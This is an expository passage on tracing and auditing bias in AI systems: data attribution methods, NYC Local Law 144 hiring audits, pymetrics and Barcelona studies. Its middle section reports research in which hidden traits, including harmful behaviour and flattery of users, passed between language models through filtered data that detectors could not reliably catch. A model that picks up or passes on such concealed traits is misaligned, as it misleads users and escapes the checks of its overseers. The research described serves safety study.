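*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attribution methods could find fewer than 100 unsafe examples mixed into 10,000 harmless conversations. Across this and other tasks, no method was best at everything, and in some tasks an ordinary classifier matched or beat the attribution methods. The methods did much worse when the harmless conversations included polite refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples. The paper calls this task "toxicity/bias filtering", but the unsafe examples came from collections of toxic and otherwise unsafe requests. Finding an abusive message is probably easier than finding text that makes a model treat women and men differently.

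### Tracing a bias

The influence formula can be adapted to bias by replacing the test loss with a bias score, B:

influence on bias = −∇Bᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

Brunet and colleagues used this approach on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Their bias score measured how much closer words such as "algebra" were to male words, and words such as "poetry" to female ones. They estimated how much each article in two collections, one from Wikipedia and one from the *New York Times*, contributed to the score. They tested their predictions by removing articles and retraining, and report that the predictions were very accurate.

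Their task was easier than tracing bias in a modern language model. The embeddings are trained on a table of how often words appear near each other. The table for the whole collection is the sum of the tables for the individual articles, so the researchers could subtract one article's counts. They also treated some of the parameters as fixed, which split H into a small block for each word.

In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) start from one person's result. Suppose a model predicts that a woman has a low income, and she suspects that biased labels are responsible. The researchers look for a few labels that, if changed, would have led to a different prediction. They can't check every possibility, because there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels from 10,000.

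They narrow the search by ranking the training examples in two ways. One ranking uses linear regression, a simpler kind of model whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Here each y is a label and each z is that label's weight, so the labels with the largest weights matter most. In the other ranking, examples come higher if they activate many of the same parts of the neural network as the woman's record. The program combines the rankings, changes the top label and retrains the network. If the prediction stays the same, it changes the next label as well, and continues until the prediction changes or it reaches a set limit. The search can be restricted to people of the same sex who received the same label.

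In more than 1,100 test cases from seven datasets, this method succeeded more often than the alternatives, including influence functions, and usually changed only a small number of labels. It checks its answer by retraining the model, which makes the result more convincing than a ranking alone. But it shows only that the prediction depended on those labels. Whether the labels were wrong would still need investigation, and changing other sets of labels might have changed the prediction too.

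### When no document is responsible

Some biases are easy to trace. ImageNet's insulting categories came from WordNet, and anyone could look them up. But a stereotype that a language model learned from how words occur together in millions of sentences may have no obvious source.

If a million sentences contribute equally to a stereotype, even a perfect attribution method would assign each a millionth of the effect, and deleting 1,000 of them would remove only 0.1% of it.

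The sentences expressing a stereotype might also be redundant. If a model can learn the stereotype fully from any 10,000 of them, removing 900,000 could leave enough to produce the same bias. Each sentence would have almost no influence on its own, although together they caused the whole bias. A list of the most influential documents would then mostly reflect small errors in estimating influence.

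In such cases, testing whole sources makes more sense, as researchers did when they trained models with and without Reddit. Similarly, Mo and colleagues tag datasets rather than single examples. They argue that complex behaviour usually comes from a dataset's overall character, and that deleting individual examples often fails to remove it.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A trait is even harder to trace when it comes from text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that was not in the required number format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy developed a preference for owls.

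Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models trained on data from a GPT-4.1 teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favourite. Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student through the data, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as detectors could reliably find the traits in the data.

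The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano influenced another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, however, influenced each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and student start with the same parameters, a single small enough training step on any output from the teacher moves the student towards the teacher.

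Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal values in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student learns to produce similar numbers by shifting its own values in the same direction, which also makes it favour owls. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. Other models represent owls differently, so the same numbers don't produce the same shift.

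### The dispute over how general the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of one method of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect depended heavily on the size of this addition, called its rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters.

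It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a Qwen student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. When the researchers restored Qwen's usual prompt, the figure fell to 0.9%, below the original model's 8.9%.

Blank and colleagues also found that traits passed from teacher to student only with low-rank training, so the two groups mostly disagree about how to interpret this result. Blank and colleagues consider the effect a special case of a more general process, because students also learned meaningless directions from their teachers, though less consistently when all parameters were trained. Their explanation may be incomplete, because Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that students copied such a direction when the researchers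 added it to the teacher directly, but not when they gave the teacher its preference through a prompt.

Even if Nief and colleagues are right, the effect could matter in practice, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models. OpenAI does not explain how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA too. Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a simple network that recognises handwritten digits, which suggests it is not limited to fine-tuned language models.

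A trait can last for several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), each student model generated the numbers used to train the next. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% for the original teachers to 55.6% for the first students and 21.1% for the tenth generation. With the system prompt removed, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal values still showed traces of a preference for owls. The researchers chose two of their three starting models because many of their answers passed the number filter, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

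Selecting data can have a similar effect, and this effect does work across different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small OLMo 2 model scored 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers kept the 25,000 pairs for which a prompt to flatter users most increased the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Other models trained on those pairs became more flattering.

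None of these experiments tested prejudice against a group of people. It is an open question whether a model that rates women's work lower could pass on this bias through lists of numbers.

### Recording which model produced the data

These experiments are a good reason to record which model generated a synthetic dataset. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the 2026 *Nature* version of the research by Cloud and colleagues, concludes that safety tests may need to examine where models and their training data come from. Under California's law, developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but a yes does not identify the model that generated it.

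A useful record would include the exact version of the model that wrote the data, the base model it came from and the instructions it received. The base model matters because a Qwen model is more likely to pick up a hidden trait from data written by another Qwen model. The record should also cover earlier generations and list any model that selected the data, even if people wrote all of it.

If a student model later turned out to be biased, its developers could use the record to test whether the synthetic data was responsible. They could have an unrelated model generate answers to the same prompts, apply the same filters and train a second student on those answers. If only the first student was biased, and this held across several random seeds, the bias probably came from the model that generated its data. The developers could then check every other model trained on that model's output.

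## What New York City's compulsory bias audits revealed

A bias audit can detect unequal results without tracing them to particular training data. The auditor only needs to know whom a tool selected and which groups those people belong to. In 2021 New York City passed the first law requiring employers to publish such audits of commercial hiring tools, and it began enforcing the law in July 2023.

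### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to such an office. It also applies to employment agencies based in the city. Both may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law places no duties on the companies that make the tools.

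A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, considers this test met only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight is therefore exempt, while a competitor that uses the same software as its main criterion is covered.

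For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability.

Some tools give scores instead. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the city's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

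The law sets no minimum ratio. In the same example, white applicants have a ratio of 0.58, well below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, but the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. The city's guidance says the law requires no action whatever the result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

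### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and emailed employers about anything the students might have missed, which left them with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

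These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the tool plays too small a part in hiring for the law to apply, or might have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses.

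The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. (Elsewhere, the paper says 96% were above 0.8, which doesn't quite match.) But employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, because an applicant who sues could use the audit as evidence. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law would cost at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. They know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8.

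### What auditors said about the work

Auditors have seen some of the results that employers did not publish. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, report that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, though this was only their impression.

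Many interviewees blamed the law's narrow scope. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted the city to keep the phrase, and it did. Some auditors found that clients first asked whether an audit was worth paying for.

Auditors often had difficulty getting data, because the software vendor usually holds it and the law doesn't require the vendor to cooperate. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed this made bias impossible.

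The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' demographic details, but some did anyway, often from applicants' names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the country's population is. If a tool received 800 applications from men and 200 from women, and selected 80 of each, the true selection rates would be 10% and 40%. Assuming 500 of each would make both rates appear to be 16% and hide the difference.

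The auditors also disagreed about their role. Some helped clients fix the problems they found, while others thought giving advice would compromise their independence. A few companies treated another of their own departments as an independent auditor. Auditors had considerable freedom to choose which data to use, and one said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

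### What 116 audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the published audits. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports from July 2023 to early November 2024, containing 116 audits that each covered one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report. Some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to save copies to compare results over time.

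At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This share is much higher than the nine in 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found, partly because an audit contains many ratios. The city's sample audit of a selection tool has 23. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and the low ones were scattered at random, about 40% of audits of that size would include at least one. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or a combination of race and sex, not sex alone.

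A ratio can also be low because the group is very small. In the city's sample audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and if it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids such unstable figures but often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants with no result.

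About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. These reports often combined data from several employers that used the same tool, as the rules allow, and readers usually couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on HireVue tools that seemed to contain some of the same results. Pooling data can hide a problem at one employer. If one company's cut-off gives women a ratio of 0.6, but its applicants make up a twentieth of a pool in which the ratio is otherwise about 1, the published ratio will still be close to 1.

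Another 16% of the reports used "test data", which the rules permit when there are too few real records. The city set no standards for test data. One audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which will show little difference between large groups however the tool scores real applicants. Another used data that gave every group the same selection rate.

The calculation for scoring tools is also weak because it relies on the median score, which employers rarely use as their cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the audit will report a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the women's ratio at that stage is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report differences across the whole range of scores.

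### How missing data can change a result

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. The law leaves them out of the ratios and requires the auditor only to report how many there were. In 83% of the audits, some applicants were missing this information, and in several they far outnumbered those who had given it.

The city's sample audit shows why this matters. The tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such people could move a group's ratio by supposing that they all belong to that group and that the tool either rejected or selected every one. With x unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

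selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. The table applies this to the sample audit, keeping the rate for white applicants at 51.7%.

| Who the unknown applicants might be | Selection rate for Black applicants (%) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published figures | 43.6 | 0.84 |
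| 22 are Black, all rejected | 41.3 | 0.798 |
| All 250 are Black, all rejected | 26.6 | 0.51 |
| All 250 are Black, all selected | 65.6 | 1.27 |

If as few as 22 of the 250 were rejected Black applicants, the ratio would go from passing to failing. Gerchick and colleagues applied the method to the real audits that gave the necessary figures and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

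That is a worst case, as they acknowledge, since the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. If their mix of races and sexes matches that of the known applicants, the share that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%. In the sample audit, about 38 of the 250 missing applicants would then be Black. The tool would have to reject 32 of them to push the ratio below 0.8, but at the rate for known Black applicants it would reject about 21. The audit would be misleading only if people who withheld their race fared much worse than those who gave it. That could happen if, for example, applicants who expect discrimination are less willing to answer, but the published figures can't show whether it did.

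To remedy this, Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. This would take almost no extra work, since the auditor usually knows the number. If the tool had selected 200 of the 250 unknown applicants, at most 50 could be Black applicants it rejected, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.75.

### The state's check on the city

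In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department enforcing the law had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted their results. All 32 had published something, so the comparison doesn't show how many other companies were breaking the law.

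The department relied mainly on complaints, but complaints often failed to reach it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits, including all those in which Gerchick and colleagues found repeated results. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know the employer used one.

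The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and check that companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter most, because an employer that has posted nothing will probably attract no complaints.

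The rules did not change in 2026, but the department became more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes how the department gained money and staff under Sam Levine, a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In September, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) called for further safeguards on AI.

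### The case for the law

Even critics see some value in Local Law 144. One person whom Groves and colleagues interviewed compared it to the first pancake, which is "always pretty awful" but makes the later ones better. Others said audits had led clients to write down what their AI systems did and to discuss them with staff for the first time. The law also produced the audits that Gerchick and colleagues criticised.

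The law may also have made employers more cautious. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers reconsider the tools in this way. Whether applicants benefit depends on what replaces the tools, since the law doesn't require an audit of human recruiters, who may be more biased.

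There is also a reasonable argument against a minimum ratio, which would ban even tests that federal law allows because they measure something the job requires. Wright and colleagues still suggest that a better law could set one, even if the number were somewhat arbitrary. They also point out that no federal body has promised to protect employers from lawsuits over audits they publish. Such protection would probably lead employers to publish more bad results, but it would take useful evidence away from applicants who had been treated unfairly.

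### What other governments copied or avoided

Few governments have copied New York's combination of an outside auditor and published ratios. Colorado began regulating bias in insurers' algorithms in November 2023 but, as Groves and colleagues note, did not require independent audits. Gerchick and colleagues cite Colorado's broader 2024 AI law, along with bills in New Jersey and Congress, as requiring regular checks of hiring systems for unequal results. Colorado's legislators postponed the state's law before it was due to take effect in February 2026. California regulators are paying closer attention to AI hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

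The EU's AI Act avoids two weaknesses of New York's law. It treats hiring tools as high-risk systems and puts most of the duties on the companies that develop them, which hold the data that New York's auditors struggled to get. It also requires developers to examine their training data for bias, while New York's audits cover only results. But developers of hiring tools will generally assess their own compliance, and they don't have to publish impact ratios. The EU has postponed these rules for hiring tools until December 2027.

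## What a bias audit can and cannot detect

Better records would have fixed only some of the weaknesses in New York's audits, because an audit's result also depends on how many applicants there are, how the auditor groups them, and which stage of hiring the records cover. For example, researchers have examined the tools of the hiring-test company pymetrics more than once, with different results.

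### A hiring tool designed to avoid adverse impact

Applicants to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, the employer picks at least 50 current employees whose play sets the standard for applicants. Pymetrics trains a classifier to tell these employees' play from that of random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score at least 0.5 out of 1. An employer with thousands of applications will probably never look at the rest.

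A model that learns to find people like the current staff could reproduce an employer's past preferences, as the program at St George's Hospital Medical School did. To prevent this, pymetrics tries to adjust each model to avoid adverse impact. In a 2021 study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers worked with company staff to inspect seven models and found that the training process did apply this constraint. The company's researchers later compared selection rates across all its applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American rules.

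The funded study checked only how the company trained seven of its models, which doesn't show how those models treat the people who later apply. The company used more than 500 models, so seven is also a very small sample. If one model in ten had a problem, a random sample of seven would include none of the problem models almost half the time.

### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined the results for real applicants, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

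With all the applications pooled, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact on them. These 82 positions received 25.9% of all Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact. If, in the affected positions, the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

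The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), overstates the evidence when it says the tools "increase racial bias". The study did not compare pymetrics with how the same employers would have hired without it, and human recruiters might have produced larger or smaller gaps.

Race was also unknown for 59.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think they probably undercounted the problem, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. But the missing data could raise or lower the ratio for any one position, as in New York's audits.

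The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Black applicants may have been less likely to have the traits a particular job required, or the games may have measured nothing useful. The data also ends in 2022, and tools that read résumés may behave differently from tools that score games.

### How pooling hides a gap

Pooling hides a gap when a tool favours a group in one job and disfavours it in another. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each:

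| Job | Black applicants recommended (%) | White applicants recommended (%) | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 | 60 | 0.86 |
| Finance | 30 | 45 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 50 | 52.5 | 0.95 |

The tool clearly fails the four-fifths rule in finance, but an audit of the pooled data would find a ratio of 0.95, which passes. A Black applicant whom the tool rejected for a finance job does not benefit from its high selection rate for warehouse applicants.

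Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the warehouse selects 60% of applicants from each group and the finance firm selects 20%. If 80 white and 20 Black applicants apply to the warehouse, and 20 white and 80 Black applicants apply to the finance firm, the pooled rates are 52% for white applicants and 28% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.54, though each employer selected both groups at the same rate.

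In the pymetrics data, even grouping similar jobs hid most of the problem. The table shows some of the results for Black applicants.

| Occupation | Impact ratio for the whole occupation | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 14.7 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 13.9 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 16.7 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 3.1 |
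| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 25.0 |

Only architecture and engineering had an overall ratio below 0.8, and that figure comes from just eight positions.

### When there are too few applicants

Testing each job separately leaves fewer applicants in each test, so real gaps become harder to distinguish from chance. Bommasani and colleagues used a standard test that divides the gap between two selection rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

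z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant.

Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.76. The combined rate, p, is 0.44 if the groups are the same size.

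- With 100 applicants in each group, z = 0.12/0.070, or about 1.7, which is not significant.
- With 200 in each group, z = 0.12/0.050, or about 2.4, which is significant.

The result of a significance test depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap, so the test can miss large gaps in small groups. If a tool selects 9 of 15 white applicants and 4 of 15 Black applicants, the Black selection rate is only 0.44 times the white rate, but z is about 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96. An employer that hires for a few posts a year might never collect enough data for the test to detect a gap. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fair, especially when few people applied.

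Testing hundreds of positions creates the opposite problem, because some will show a significant gap by chance. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this in the 10.6% figure by using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold that aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags. Without it, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers point out that a regulator deciding which employers to investigate might reasonably prefer the longer, uncorrected list.

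An auditor can partly avoid the choice between pooling and small samples by combining several years of records for the same job, but only if the employer used the same model throughout.

### People whom every employer rejects

Even a perfect audit of one employer can't show what happens to its applicants at other employers. Many companies buy screening tools from the same few vendors, and Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that more than one employer used. An applicant who fails one of these models at one company will get the same score at any other company that uses it.

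Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If rejections had been independent and occurred at the average rate of 41.8%, the share would have been about 3%. At the researchers' request, pymetrics also scored 939 applicants with 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

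It is less certain that sharing a vendor caused this. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict. But its designers had made the résumés similarly appealing. Real applicants differ, and even employers that judge independently tend to reject the same weak candidates. A better comparison would follow real people who apply to some employers that share a vendor and others that don't.

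### An audit from registration to hiring

Most hiring tools are only one part of a longer process. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. It has seven stages:

1. An employer sends the agency a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms.
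4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns a list of matching profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides whom to hire.

The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal:

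| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted (%) | Men shortlisted (%) | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53 | 9.44 | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43 | 9.45 | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74 | 8.12 | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12 | 11.74 | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00 | 11.87 | 0.76 |

Women were shortlisted as often as men for part-time and low-paid work, but less often for full-time and better-paid work. The salary figures must leave out many records, because men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands.

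Galdón-Clavell's claim that a New York-style audit would have found the system non-discriminatory is probably too strong. In 2017 the agency shortlisted roughly 18% of candidates overall, and the rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points. That implies a ratio of about 0.7 between the two rates, a disparity that a simple comparison of shortlisting rates would have caught. The gap disappears mainly when an auditor looks only at who registered and who got hired. The hiring figures are less reliable because the agency does not systematically record what employers do with its shortlists.

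By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points, although there is no record of anyone deliberately changing the system. The result of an audit can therefore depend on when it is done.

Some groups were too small, or their data too incomplete, for the audit to show much about them. The agency shortlisted 3.5% of the 285 records for non-binary candidates, or about ten. The figures by country of origin are harder to trust. According to the audit, the agency forwarded 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU to employers, which would be less than one person.

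An audit can also miss people who are missing from the data. People over 55 made up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the agency's records included none of them. An impact ratio can't reveal this, since a group with no recorded applicants has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell noticed the absence only by comparing the records with a labour survey. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have deleted their records before the audit.

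### Tasks that nobody audits

Hiring at least produces a list of applicants that an auditor can compare. An AI agent that books appointments or orders lunch makes many small choices for one person, and nobody sees what it would have chosen for someone else.

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in such tasks. They took everyday activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turn each one into a situation with two reasonable options. They then had the model play 20 invented people from each of several groups defined by race, gender or politics, and recorded which option each person chose.

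They collected 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while all the others did. In another, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a preprinted one. Across 20 situations, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking form, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. An agent that phoned a clinic or texted a plumber because it assumed its user preferred informal channels could leave that user without a written record to support a later complaint.

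The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. If a situation produced no significant difference, they could have the model write a replacement up to three times. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each try, four tries would produce at least one about 19% of the time. But when they gave 306 of the situations to models from Google and Alibaba, the groups' choices fell in the same order in more than 92% of cases, so most of the differences are probably not due to chance. However, all three models played the same characters, and a language model had written those characters' personalities and preferences, so some of the stereotypes may have come from these descriptions. The study also did not test agents working for real users.

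Asking the public which cases matter is only a partial solution. Researchers asked 500 Americans to choose which of two cases more urgently needed review, and people who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it "definitely fits".

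### Who pays auditors and what they can see

Companies often pay for audits of their own products, and whoever pays can influence which question the auditor answers. In New York, an employer or vendor usually hires the auditor, and pymetrics funded the 2021 study of seven of its models. Payment doesn't make a finding false, and nothing in the later research contradicts what that study found.

Public funding can also limit what an audit covers. A European Union research grant supported the Barcelona audit, but its terms limited the work to bias. Galdón-Clavell had identified privacy and governance as possible risks but could not assess them. Galdón-Clavell, who also works for the auditing company Eticas, recommends that organisations monitor their systems continuously with help from outside evaluators. This is sensible, since the gap in Barcelona changed so much in five years, but it would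 also create work for companies like Eticas.

A firm can influence the evidence it supplies to an auditor, so the terms of access matter as much as the fee. Bommasani and colleagues signed an agreement that barred pymetrics from vetoing or editing their research. The company had 30 days to read a draft and could demand only the removal of confidential information. If the findings were negative, it could start to fix the problems and have the publication describe those efforts.

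This agreement protected the researchers' independence but also restricted their work. They had to delete the data when the agreement ended and could not share it, so other researchers cannot repeat the analysis. They received applicants' game data and scores, but could not see how pymetrics had developed its models.

In Barcelona, the auditors had five years of records from the surrounding process but almost no information about the software. TalentClue's owner did not reveal how the platform matched and ranked people, even to the agency using it. Being able to run their own inputs through the system, which Cen and Alur consider the minimum for an audit, would have helped the auditors. Galdón-Clavell cites 2024 research by Casper and colleagues arguing that a rigorous audit needs more, including access to a system's internal workings and to information about how people developed and used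 it.

### Why results seldom reveal the cause

An impact ratio of 0.75 at a pymetrics client could have several causes, which need different remedies but can't be told apart from the ratio alone. The employer might have chosen 50 employees who were nearly all white. It might have chosen a varied group, but the games might reward familiarity with computer games, which could differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the job. The cut-off of 0.5 might turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in recommendations. Or the groups might differ in a trait that the job requires.

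The Barcelona audit had the same difficulty, with more possible causes. Women might have registered with different qualifications from men, but the audit's dataset did not include skills or work experience. TalentClue might have ranked women lower. The analysts might have preferred men. The platform let them filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or search terms they used. Galdón-Clavell concludes that the available data can't separate these explanations.

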